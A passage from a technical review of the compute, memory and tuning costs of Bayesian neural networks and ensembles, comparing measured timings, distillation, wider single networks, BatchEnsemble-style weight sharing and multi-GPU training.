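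Much of the memory and compute SWAG uses is avoidable, because its average weights also work as an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of 20 such networks had an NLL of 0.754, compared with 0.772 for the full SWAG ensemble. Sampling around the averages took 102 times as much memory and ten times as many network runs, and made predictions slightly worse on images like those in the training data.

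### Measured times for a deep ensemble and two BNNs

Formulas that count epochs and network runs don't account for differences in how long each one takes. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025) measured these times for networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Chemists use such networks in place of much slower quantum-mechanical calculations.

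They compared a deep ensemble of five networks with two single BNNs, one mean-field and one radial, each using 20 weight samples. Each network had only 2,642 weights. The dataset contained 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide. A second test used only a fifth of the training and validation data. In the table, energy error is the mean absolute error in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. Calibration error measures the gap between the stated and observed coverage of prediction intervals. NLL can be negative because it uses probability densities, which can exceed 1.

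| Training data and method | Training (hours) | Prediction (seconds) | Energy error | NLL | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, deep ensemble | 1.30 | 0.03 | 6 | −4.2 | 0.10 |
| Full, mean-field BNN | 1.16 | 0.64 | 21 | −2.9 | 0.13 |
| Full, radial BNN | 0.91 | 0.71 | 21 | −2.2 | 0.06 |
| Reduced, deep ensemble | 0.16 | 0.03 | 35 | −3.3 | 0.20 |
| Reduced, mean-field BNN | 0.35 | 0.64 | 54 | −0.5 | 0.27 |
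| Reduced, radial BNN | 0.10 | 0.71 | 77 | 58 | 0.05 |

Training five ordinary networks took only slightly longer than training one BNN, because an epoch took 0.22 seconds for an ordinary network and 0.77 seconds for the radial BNN with the same batch size. On five processors, the ensemble would train in about 16 minutes, while either BNN would still need about an hour. An ensemble of five BNNs, which Farris and colleagues did not test, would take roughly five hours on one processor.

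The deep ensemble was also more than 20 times faster at prediction. It needs five network runs instead of 20, which explains only a factor of four. The rest probably comes from drawing weights and from the software that manages them. This overhead matters most in tiny networks, so the gap could be much smaller for an image classifier.

The deep ensemble had the lowest energy error and NLL in both tests, while the radial BNN had the best calibration. With the reduced training set, the BNNs had lower root mean squared errors for forces, at 1.65 and 1.43 electronvolts per ångström compared with 2.64 for the ensemble. On a second dataset of small organic molecules, the BNNs made fewer large energy errors, but the ensemble had a lower average error and a far better NLL. The ensemble's uncertainty was also more informative on this dataset. Its rank correlation with actual error was 0.44, compared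 with 0.15 and 0.11 for the BNNs.

### Measured training times for image classifiers

In *URSABench*, Vadera, Li and colleagues (2022) measured training time for larger networks. The next table gives their averages for a ResNet-50 and a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with training time relative to one ordinary network. Stochastic gradient HMC is HMC with gradients computed on small batches of data. Its cyclical form repeatedly raises and lowers the step size to reach different solutions.

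| Method | Relative training time | Accuracy (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.0 | 86.1 | 0.625 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.0 | 87.2 | 0.554 |
| Stochastic gradient HMC | 4.0 | 86.6 | 0.599 |
| Cyclical version, 9 samples | 4.0 | 87.3 | 0.506 |
| Cyclical version, 50 samples | 18.0 | 88.0 | 0.446 |
| SWAG, separate variances only | 5.9 | 82.4 | 0.735 |

Training one SWAG model took almost as long as training six ordinary networks, mostly because of collecting weights for the Gaussian. By contrast, the schedule that Jordahn and colleagues used for WRN-28-10 adds at most 25 epochs to 200, or 12.5%. SWAG's training time therefore depends heavily on the schedule. The SWAG accuracy in the table is a poor guide to the full method's accuracy, since this version left out the part of the covariance that captures correlations between weights.

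Vadera and colleagues did not include a deep ensemble. This omission matters because an ensemble of four ordinary networks would have taken as long to train as the nine-sample cyclical method.

### Prediction on small devices

Memory and prediction time matter most on devices such as cameras and robots. Vadera and colleagues also ran their networks on a Jetson TX2, a small computer with 8 GB of memory shared between its main and graphics processors. Only 12 of the 50 WRN-28-10 networks they sampled with stochastic gradient HMC fit in that memory. The weights of those 12 would take just 1.75 GB at 32 bits, so a device can need much more memory than the stored weights take up.

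Running those 12 networks took about 12 times as long as running one ordinary network. The extra compute had almost no benefit on CIFAR-10, where the 12 networks had an accuracy of 96.6%, compared with 96.3% for the ordinary network, and an NLL of 0.140, compared with 0.138.

*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) reports prediction times on two ARM processors of the kind found in phones and small computers. It compares a single network, ten separate networks, and one network with ten alternative last layers. The tests used LeNet-5, a small image classifier, and an even smaller regression network. Times are in milliseconds per batch, measured after a compiler had optimised the code.

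| Network and processor | One network | Ten last layers | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, Cortex-A72 | 8.17 | 7.94 | 81.69 |
| LeNet-5, Cortex-A76 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 25.49 |
| Regression network, Cortex-A72 | 0.99 | 2.93 | 9.92 |
| Regression network, Cortex-A76 | 0.46 | 1.22 | 4.58 |

Ten networks took ten times as long as one, as the formula predicts. Ten last layers added very little time to LeNet-5 but tripled the time for the regression network, where the last layers account for most of the computation. Repeating only the last layer therefore saves the most time in networks with large earlier layers.

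Klein also tested a way to avoid weight sampling in a mean-field BNN. It passes a mean and a variance through each layer instead of a single number. For a unit that computes $a=\sum_j w_j x_j$ from independent weights and inputs, these are

$$\mathbb{E}[a]=\sum_j \mathbb{E}[w_j]\,\mathbb{E}[x_j], \qquad \mathrm{Var}[a]=\sum_j\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[w_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]-\mathbb{E}[w_j]^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_j]^2\Bigr)$$

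After each activation function, the method replaces the true distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. One pass through the network then gives both a prediction and its uncertainty.

For ten images on the Cortex-A72, this single pass through LeNet-5 took 10.0 milliseconds, while running the network with 30 weight samples took 1,196 milliseconds. But Klein ran the sampled BNN in Pyro, a general-purpose library for probabilistic models, without compiling it. An ordinary LeNet-5 took 0.754 milliseconds when compiled, so 30 compiled runs would take about 23 milliseconds, plus the time to draw the weights. By that estimate, the single pass is a little over twice as fast as compiled sampling would be, and most of the measured 119-fold speed-up comes from better software.

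The approximation hardly changed accuracy, but it lowered AUROC for OOD detection from 0.986 to 0.966 with LeNet-5 and raised it from 0.812 to 0.858 with a smaller network. The approximation is more accurate for total uncertainty than for its epistemic part. In an artificial example with strong disagreement between samples, the Gaussian version underestimated mutual information by 44%.

### The cost of tuning

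The training times above leave out the search for good settings. Vadera and colleagues acknowledge that this favours methods with many settings to choose.

For SWAG, Jordahn and colleagues tried 21 learning rates on each of 30 trained networks, which made 630 runs for one combination of dataset and architecture. Each run took 100 epochs with the smaller image networks. One tuned SWAG model therefore took 2,100 epochs on top of the original 100, for a total equal to training 22 ordinary networks.

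Most of this training looks avoidable. Tuning the learning rate on one member and reusing it for the other 19 would cut the training of a 20-member ensemble from 44,000 epochs to 6,000, compared with 2,000 for a deep ensemble of the same size. Jordahn and colleagues did not test this shortcut, but Eschenhagen and colleagues shared one prior precision among all members of their Laplace mixtures.

Other methods differ widely in how much compute each tuning attempt takes. For last-layer Laplace, Jordahn and colleagues tried 21 values of the prior precision without retraining the network or recomputing the curvature. Monte Carlo dropout needs a new training run for every dropout rate, and they tried at least seven rates. The variational method iVON also needs retraining. It did badly on several of their tasks. They suspect that more tuning would have helped, but they decided it would take too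 much compute.

Farris and colleagues ran 60 trials of 3,000 epochs to choose a method's settings. At the speeds they measured on the full titanium dioxide data, such a search would take about 79 hours for the mean-field BNN and 11 hours for an ordinary network, if no trial stopped early. The final training took little more than an hour in either case.

### Distilling an ensemble into one network

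Distillation can remove most of the extra cost of prediction. It trains a new network, called the student, to reproduce the averaged probabilities $\bar p$ of an existing ensemble. If the student outputs probabilities $q$, training minimises

$$-\sum_c \bar p_c(x)\log q_c(x)$$

over many inputs. The finished student needs one network run and stores one set of weights. This doesn't save any training, since the ensemble has to exist first.

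A student trained this way learns only the average of the members' predictions, so it loses the information about their disagreement that is needed to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

A distilled network may not reproduce the average well either. Vadera and colleagues sampled networks with stochastic gradient HMC and distilled them into one student network of the same architecture. The table compares the student with an ordinary network and with as many of the sampled networks as fit on the Jetson. Each entry gives accuracy in percent, then NLL.

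| Dataset and network | Sampled networks | Ordinary network | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 96.6, 0.140 | 96.3, 0.138 | 95.0, 0.169 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 73.8, 1.222 | 73.2, 1.302 | 73.2, 1.088 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 81.1, 0.784 | 80.6, 0.785 | 78.5, 0.839 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.8, 0.920 | 76.0, 0.962 | 73.6, 1.086 |

In three of the four cases, the student was worse than an ordinarily trained network, which takes just as long to run. But it was sometimes better at OOD detection. With WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.812, compared with 0.776 for the ordinary network. Vadera and colleagues suggest that a larger student might do better, but that would reduce the saving in compute.

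Other kinds of distillation are meant to preserve the disagreement between ensemble members. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two existing approaches. One trains a small student for each member, often with shared weights, but tends to lose much of the disagreement when the students are much smaller than the originals. The other trains one student to output a distribution over class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet, but this training is unstable.

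Their own method treats the members as random draws from a Gaussian process. For a single output, the student learns a mean $\mu(x)$ and $q$ further values $\Phi(x)$, and generates new ensemble members as

$$f(x)=\mu(x)+\Phi(x)^\top z, \qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

The student runs once per input. Each additional prediction then takes a new draw of $z$ and $q$ multiplications, and the variance between predictions is $\Phi(x)^\top\Phi(x)$. Park and colleagues report better uncertainty estimates than with earlier distillation methods, including on shifted data. They tested the method on deep ensembles but expect it to work unchanged for BNNs.

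The student learns how the ensemble members disagree only from the inputs used for distillation. Park and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the student's distribution at those inputs approaches the correct one as the number of ensemble members grows. At other inputs, their bound on the error increases with distance from the nearest distillation input. They therefore recommend distilling on data similar to what the student will receive, which is hard to do if the aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs.

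## Can one larger network, or an ensemble with shared weights, do the same for less?

One larger network can often predict as well as an ensemble of ordinary networks, but it may need more weights to do so, and it has no separate members whose disagreement can be measured. An ensemble with shared weights takes far less memory than separate networks, but its members can be so alike that averaging them helps little.

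### A larger network with the same score

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared ensembles with larger single networks that predict about equally well. In one test, the ensemble was four ResNet-18s and the single network was a WideResNet-18-4, which has the same depth but is four times as wide. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way.

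The ensemble and the wide network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images. The correlation between their per-image improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as one would expect between two ensembles with equal scores.

This comparison matches the wide network and the ensemble on performance, not compute. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, so the wide network should have about 16 times as many weights as one ResNet-18 and four times as many as the whole ensemble.

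Abe and colleagues then asked whether disagreement between members explains why ensembles are more cautious on unfamiliar data. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as $U(p)=1-\sum_c p_c^2$. This is the sum of the class variances, which split into two parts as in the first section:

$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k \lVert p_k-\bar p\rVert^2}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k U(p_k)}_{\text{average member's uncertainty}}$$

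They measured both parts for 13 ensembles of five networks each, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. As expected, the networks within an ensemble disagreed more on the unfamiliar data. But among images on which the average network was equally uncertain, they disagreed almost equally about familiar and unfamiliar ones. Disagreement was higher on unfamiliar data mainly because the individual networks were less certain there, which a single network's output would also show.

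Every unfamiliar image in this test belonged to one of the training classes. Some came from newer or differently collected datasets, and others were artificially corrupted. The result concerns covariate shift, so disagreement might still help flag images from new classes.

Accuracy on the original test set also predicted accuracy on a shifted one, and the relationship was close to linear for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. It was almost the same for ensembles, with coefficients that differed by at most 1%. An ensemble was better than its members on shifted images, but no better than a single network with the same accuracy on the original test set. Results were similar for NLL and the Brier score, and for ensembles that mixed architectures.

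This pattern has been observed, but it is not guaranteed to hold for every kind of shift. A plausible reason is that averaging and widening correct mostly the same errors, as the image-by-image comparison suggests.

### Why averaging can be equivalent to widening

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of this equivalence for a simplified kind of network. A random-feature model computes $D$ features of the input with random weights $\omega_i$ that never change, and training fits only the weights $\theta_i$ of the last layer:

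$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\theta_i\,\phi(\omega_i,x)$$

The model is overparameterised when its features outnumber the $N$ training examples. Many settings of $\theta$ then fit the data exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest norm.

As $D$ grows, the prediction converges to $h_\infty(x)$, the prediction of the infinitely wide model. A model of finite width predicts $h_\infty(x)$ plus an error that depends on which features it drew. Dern and colleagues proved that this error averages to zero, so an infinite ensemble of finite-width models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model.

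With a finite budget, the two are only approximately equal. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance of one model's prediction is

$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)] = \frac{c\,v(x)}{D-N-1}$$

where $v(x)$ is the Gaussian process posterior variance from the section on unfamiliar inputs, without noise, and $c$ does not depend on $x$. Take 100 training examples and 4,000 features. Four models with 1,000 features each have an average with variance $c\,v(x)/(4\times 899)$, or $c\,v(x)/3596$. One model with all 4,000 has variance $c\,v(x)/3899$, only 8% lower. With 600 features in total, or 150 per member, the single model's variance is 61% lower. The equivalence is therefore close only when each member has many more features than there are examples.

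The proof covers regression, requires features without very heavy tails, and assumes no ridge penalty (the equivalent of weight decay). With a small penalty, the difference between the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model grows at most in proportion to the penalty. The largest gap between this theory and practice is that real networks learn their features. Still, ensembles and single networks with equal numbers of weights had similar errors in experiments with fully connected networks on house prices.

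*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) proves that dividing a fixed number of features among more members always increases the expected error if the features are Gaussian and each model uses its best ridge penalty. The increase is small while every member remains overparameterised. Ensembles also performed well over a wider range of penalties, so an ensemble could beat a single model with a badly tuned penalty.

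### Spending a fixed budget on real networks

In experiments with networks that learn their features, the ensemble often does better than the single network. Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020), in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, divided the 36.8 million weights of a WRN-28-10 among 16 networks, each a quarter as wide. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble was 82.5% accurate, compared with 80.6% for the single network. They tuned the training settings separately for each network size.

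Splitting the budget helped at nearly every size tested, including with a translation model, but not at the smallest sizes, because very narrow networks make errors that averaging cannot remove. The study measured only accuracy and translation quality, but *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) found the same advantage for NLL after temperature scaling. Running several narrow networks was only moderately slower than running one wide one.

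Results are similar when compute per prediction is fixed. *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (2020) reports that an ensemble of two EfficientNet image classifiers of size b3 was more accurate on ImageNet than a single EfficientNet of the next size up, and needed less compute. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) reports that ensembles used compute more efficiently than the largest single networks, but single networks did better with small compute budgets.

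These findings are compatible with those of Abe and colleagues. A larger network can match an ensemble's predictions, but at a given size or amount of compute, the ensemble may predict better. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy, and that the better choice may depend on the budget.

A shortage of training data strengthens the case for ensembles. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They tuned the weight decay for each model size and needed up to 30 times the usual value. By extrapolation, they estimated that the loss would approach 3.43 as a single model grew, and 3.34 as more models with 300 million weights each were added to an ensemble. An ensemble of three such models already had a loss below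 3.43.

The random-feature theorem rules this out when regularisation is optimal, so feature learning is a likely reason for the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that separately trained models learn different useful features of the same data. Tuning the members for the ensemble, with more passes through the data and less weight decay, lowered the limit further, to 3.27. They also distilled eight models into one with 300 million weights, which kept 83% of the improvement.

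The result also depends on how large the single model can be. In simulations for *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), widening one model worked better than ensembling at low compute budgets. At larger budgets, ensembling reached a lower loss when the single model's width was capped. When the cap was 16 times higher, the widest single model did better than the ensemble.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how the benefit of averaging changes with model size. They used an estimate of the unavoidable loss to divide each model's avoidable loss into a part that averaging removes and a part that remains. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the part that averaging removes shrinks more slowly. For one family of models, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the removable part by 31%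 and the remaining part by 42%. Ensembles should therefore become more competitive with single models at larger scales, though this trend alone does not show at what scale ensembles would overtake single models.

### What these comparisons leave open

None of these studies compared an ensemble of BNNs with one larger BNN. Abe and colleagues included Monte Carlo dropout only as a single model, in the test of performance on shifted images. A fair comparison would hold both storage and the number of network runs equal. For example, five mean-field BNNs store as many numbers as one mean-field BNN with five times as many weights as each of them, or one ordinary network with ten times as many.

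In theory, BNNs should behave differently. In the variance formula above, disagreement between ordinary networks falls to zero as they get wider, much as Kirsch found in small networks, but the posterior variance $v(x)$ of an infinitely wide BNN does not fall to zero. A wider network can therefore replace the averaging in a deep ensemble, but not a BNN's uncertainty about which function is right.

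Dern and colleagues show that disagreement between ordinary members measures how far one model's prediction is, on average, from that of an infinitely wide model. With Gaussian features, this disagreement is proportional to $v(x)$, so it is also a Bayesian measure of uncertainty. With ReLU features, the disagreement and $v(x)$ differed substantially. Abe and colleagues similarly found that exact Bayesian inference, unlike a deep ensemble, gave more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs even after they controlled for noise. But D'Angelo and Henning showed that the exact posterior does so only with a suitable kernel.

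The lack of disagreement in a single larger network matters little if the aim is a lower NLL, but it matters more if disagreement is used to choose which examples a person should label.

### Members that share one weight matrix

BatchEnsemble keeps several members but stores most of their weights only once. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, give each layer a shared matrix $W$ and each member $k$ two learned vectors, $r_k$ and $s_k$. The member's own weight matrix is

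$$W_k = W\circ(r_k s_k^\top)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The weight from input $i$ to output $j$ is therefore $W_{ij}\,r_{k,i}\,s_{k,j}$. A program does not have to build this matrix. For each member, it

1. multiplies the layer's inputs by $r_k$, entry by entry,
2. applies the shared matrix $W$,
3. multiplies the outputs by $s_k$, entry by entry, and applies the activation function.

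A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a shared matrix of 1,000,000 weights. Each member adds 1,000 numbers in $r_k$ and 1,000 in $s_k$, so four members need 1,008,000 numbers in total. Four separate layers would need 4,000,000. Low-rank adapters for language models save memory in a similar way, but they add a low-rank matrix to the shared one instead of multiplying the shared one by it.

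To make a prediction, the program copies the input once for each member and runs the copies as one batch. With four members, this still takes about four times as much arithmetic as one network, but a processor with spare capacity can do much of it in parallel. Wen, Tran and Ba report that four members ran three times as fast as an ordinary ensemble and used a third of the memory. They found that accuracy and uncertainty estimates were competitive with an ordinary ensemble's on image classification and translation.

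The saving restricts how the members can differ. A member can only rescale all the weights from an input or all the weights to an output. In a layer with two inputs and two outputs, for example, two members cannot differ by doubling only the two weights on the diagonal of the weight matrix.

### BatchEnsemble tested again

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) found that this restriction can remove most of the benefit. The study trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and compared one network with four members or four dropout samples. In the table, "corrupted" means images with the most severe level of damage. AUROC measures how well each method detects images of house numbers, and disagreement is the epistemic part of the entropy on those images.

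| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL | NLL, corrupted | AUROC (%) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1 | 3.4 | 0.237 | 2.545 | 89.3 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6 | 2.1 | 0.210 | 2.054 | 88.4 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8 | 3.2 | 0.230 | 2.357 | 88.8 | 0.010 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2 | 0.7 | 0.152 | 1.682 | 92.4 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble scored close to the single network on every measure, and its members' predictions hardly differed, even on images of house numbers. Monte Carlo dropout, which also stores only one network, had a better NLL and ECE.

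Zamyatin and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on handwritten digits to examine the ensemble members more closely. BatchEnsemble's members had nearly parallel weight vectors and almost always predicted the same class, whether the inputs were digits, corrupted digits or pictures of clothing. Separately trained networks differed in both weights and predictions.

BatchEnsemble saved memory, with 11.22 million weights compared with 44.71 million for the deep ensemble, but it saved little training time. Training took 15 minutes for one network, 61 for BatchEnsemble and 75 for the deep ensemble. Every BatchEnsemble member was trained on every image, which quadrupled the size of each batch. Dividing the batch among the members would be faster, but each member would then learn from only a quarter of the images at each step.

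The new test used a smaller network than the original study and trained it for 75 epochs instead of at least 250. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of the original success came from larger networks and longer training, but they did not repeat the original experiment. Their result is strong evidence that the members of a BatchEnsemble can become nearly identical, but not that they always do.

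Letting the ensemble members differ more helped a little. In a convolutional network, BatchEnsemble normally rescales whole channels. A version that also varied the weights within each filter raised disagreement between members on images of house numbers from 0.010 to 0.043 and AUROC from 88.8% to 91.1%, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 93.1%.

### Other ways to fit several members into one network

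A rank-1 BNN uses the same kind of matrix as BatchEnsemble but learns a distribution over the vectors $r$ and $s$ instead of fixed values. The shared matrix $W$ keeps one value per weight. With a mean and a standard deviation for each vector entry, the example layer needs 1,004,000 numbers, while a mean-field layer needs 2,000,000. The distribution can also have several components, each with its own means and standard deviations, which gives a small Bayesian ensemble with one shared matrix. Four components bring the total to 1,016,000 numbers.

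Training several networks separately still seems to help when each one is a rank-1 BNN. In the eye-scan tests by Band and colleagues, an ensemble of three separately trained rank-1 networks did better than a single one.

MIMO (multi-input multi-output) trains one network to classify several images at once. With three ensemble members, the first layer receives three different images stacked together, and three output layers each predict the label of one image. Because the images are unrelated, training favors partly separate paths for them. To make a prediction, the network receives three copies of the same image, and the program averages the three outputs. Only the first and last layers grow, so a prediction takes little more compute than one from an ordinary network. The members share the limited capacity of the layers between, which could be a problem in a small network.

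Packed-Ensembles run several narrow networks side by side as one network. Splitting the units of the example layer into four groups of 250, with connections only within each group, would leave $4\times250^2=250{,}000$ weights. Doubling the layer's width first gives four groups of 500 and $4\times500^2=1{,}000{,}000$ weights, as many as the original. Unlike in BatchEnsemble, the four members share no weights. The method is essentially the fixed-budget split that Chirkova and colleagues tested, run in a single pass. Their results therefore give some reason to expect it to work when the budget is not too small.

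### Turning one trained network into several BNNs

ABNN, or adaptable BNN, is a newer design that starts from an ordinary trained network. Franchi, Laurent and colleagues, in *Make Me a BNN*, add noise to the normalisation layers, which most modern networks already have. Such a layer shifts and rescales a value $h$ using a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$. ABNN makes the scale random:

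$$\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}\,\gamma(1+\epsilon)+\beta, \qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

Franchi and colleagues then train only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for a few more epochs. They repeat this step three or four times from the same trained network to get several members. To make the members differ, they give randomly chosen classes five or seven times the usual weight in each member's loss. The members of the resulting Bayesian ensemble share almost all their weights.

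The next table gives their results on CIFAR-100 with three members. Each column named after a network gives accuracy in percent, followed by NLL. AUROC, in percent, is again for house numbers, and training time is in hours on one graphics processor.

| Method | ResNet-50 | AUROC | Hours | WRN-28-10 | AUROC | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 78.3, 0.905 | 77.9 | 1.7 | 80.3, 0.963 | 64.2 | 4.2 |
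| Monte Carlo dropout | 76.9, 0.858 | 77.1 | 1.7 | 79.2, 0.758 | 80.1 | 4.2 |
| BatchEnsemble | 66.6, 1.788 | 74.6 | 17.2 | 82.3, 0.835 | 78.2 | 25.6 |
| MIMO | 79.0, 0.876 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 80.2, 0.822 | 72.0 | 12.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 80.9, 0.713 | 80.8 | 6.8 | 82.5, 0.903 | 67.9 | 16.6 |
| ABNN | 77.8, 0.828 | 82.0 | 2.0 | 80.4, 0.734 | 78.7 | 5.0 |

ABNN took less than a third of the deep ensemble's training time. Its AUROC was higher with both networks, but its accuracy was two to three points lower and close to that of a single network. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the deep ensemble was better at detecting pictures of textures, with an AUROC of 83.4%, against 82.0% for ABNN and 80.9% for a single network.

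The NLL results with WRN-28-10 probably make ABNN look better than it is. The deep ensemble had an ECE of 22.9%, which is too high to come from overconfidence alone at 82.5% accuracy. Fitting a temperature after averaging would therefore probably have lowered its NLL. Monte Carlo dropout came close to ABNN on this network without extra training.

ABNN saves on training and storage but not on prediction. Each of its three members used three noise samples, so one prediction took nine forward passes, compared with three for a deep ensemble of three networks. ABNN's members were also less diverse than separately trained networks, and its results varied more between runs than those of a single network.

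BatchEnsemble was two points more accurate than a single network with WRN-28-10 but almost 12 points less accurate with ResNet-50, and it took longer to train than the deep ensemble with both. MIMO gained little except a lower NLL and better detection with WRN-28-10. Franchi and colleagues ran MIMO with $\rho=1$. In MIMO's original form, this setting makes all the inputs copies of the same image during training as well as at test time, so training would not push the network to develop separate paths. If they used the same convention, these results are weak evidence of how well MIMO can perform.

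### Several last layers on one network

A last-layer ensemble shares everything except the final layer. The shared layers compute the features once, and $K$ small final layers turn them into $K$ predictions. As Klein's timings showed, this adds very little to the time for one network if the shared part is large. But because the final layers are all trained on the same features and labels, they tend to learn nearly the same function.

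Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, tried to prevent this with a penalty on similar outputs. Each member first computes a short vector of $d$ values from the shared features, then its class probabilities from that vector. For a batch of $N$ inputs, the members' centred vectors form a matrix $Z$ with $Kd$ columns. Training adds a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{Kd}\left\lVert \frac1N Z^\top Z - I\right\rVert_F^2$$

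to the usual loss. The penalty is zero when every column has a variance of 1 and no two columns are correlated, so it discourages the members from computing the same thing. An older approach only made their weight vectors point in different directions, which need not change their predictions much.

With ten members and a small network on CIFAR-10, the variance between members' predictions, in thousandths, was 0.05 with the older approach, 9.3 with the new penalty and 22.1 for a deep ensemble. ECE was 13.5%, 9.0% and 3.5% respectively, compared with 11.9% for one network. The new penalty recovered a good part of the deep ensemble's diversity and some of its calibration. Despite the added diversity, the new penalty's AUROC for detecting images from new CIFAR-10 classes was only 59.1%, below the 62.3% that one network achieved with its ordinary confidence.

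Results were better with features from a stronger network. On a ResNet-18 with 94% accuracy, 32 members with the new penalty had an AUROC of 85.8% for images similar to CIFAR-10 and 91.2% for very different ones. The older approach reached 84.3% and 89.2%. The new penalty also reduced ECE from 4.4% to 0.8%. Too strong a penalty lowered the two AUROCs to 76.5% and 83.3%.

Yet the confidence of the same ResNet-18 with only its original last layer reached 85.9% and 90.9%. A detector based on distances to stored training examples did best, with 88.7% and 93.4%. The extra last layers provide a measure of disagreement in one run of the network, but on this test they detected unfamiliar images no better than the network's confidence did.

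## How can training be spread over many processors?

Training can be divided among processors by ensemble member, weight sample, data or part of the model. Dividing it by member is the simplest, because members exchange nothing until they make a prediction. The other three methods need constant communication, but they can speed up the training of a single BNN or make it possible to train one that is too large for one processor. All four methods shorten training time without reducing the number of calculations.

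### What each processor holds and sends

Networks usually train on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of simple calculations at once.

| Work divided by | Each GPU holds | GPUs exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Member | One or more whole members | Nothing until prediction |
| Weight sample | A full copy of one BNN, the whole batch of data and its own weight samples | Gradients, after every batch |
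| Data | A full copy of the network and part of the batch | Gradients, after every batch |
| Part of the model | Some of the weights | Intermediate results, during every network run |

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that an ensemble trains as fast as one network if every member has its own GPU, but the number of GPUs rarely matches the number of members. *MotherNets* (2018) assigns one waiting network to each free GPU. If there are more GPUs than networks, several GPUs train the same network, each on part of the data. Methods that collect their members one after another from a single training run cannot train each member on a separate GPU.

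In data parallelism, each GPU computes gradients on its own part of the batch. The GPUs then average these gradients, which keeps all copies of the network identical. A mean-field version of WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million means and as many standard deviations, so each GPU must combine 292 MB of gradients with the others after every batch. Dividing the weight samples instead of the data requires the same amount of communication.

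There are several ways to divide the model itself. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, which sit idle while waiting for each other. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weight matrix, which keeps all the GPUs busy but requires very fast connections between them. Sharding stores a fraction of the weights on each GPU and gathers a full layer just before the GPUs need it.

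### Less waiting, more compute

A job that runs for ten hours on ten GPUs uses 100 GPU-hours. In practice, spreading a job over more GPUs raises this total, because GPUs spend time communicating and waiting.

*Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of using more GPUs to train FourCastNet, a weather model. The batch size stayed at 64 while the number of GPUs rose from 16 to 64. With four times as many GPUs, training was only 2.6 times as fast, taking 16 hours instead of 41. Compute rose from 651 GPU-hours to 1,034, and energy use rose 43%, from 136 to 195 kilowatt-hours.

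These figures suggest dividing an ensemble by member first. With 64 GPUs and four FourCastNet members, training all the members at once on 16 GPUs each would take about 41 hours and 2,604 GPU-hours. Training them one after another, each on all 64 GPUs, would take about 65 hours and 4,136 GPU-hours.

Larger batches keep the GPUs busier, but batches that are too large make the network less accurate. When Huber and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 256 images per GPU, its error stayed near 28% up to 32 GPUs, or a batch of 8,192. With 256 GPUs and a batch of 65,536, it reached 42%. FourCastNet's limit was far lower, at a batch of 32 to 64, so data parallelism alone can't use thousands of GPUs to train a model like it. This is one reason to divide the work in other ways.

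### Several members on one GPU

A small network leaves most of a GPU idle, so several members can often train on one GPU at little extra cost. The program stacks their weight matrices and inputs and multiplies them all in one operation. If member $k$ has weights $W_k$ and loss $L_k$, it then computes gradients for the sum of the losses. Since no other member's loss depends on $W_k$,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial W_k}\sum_{j=1}^{K}L_j = \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial W_k}$$

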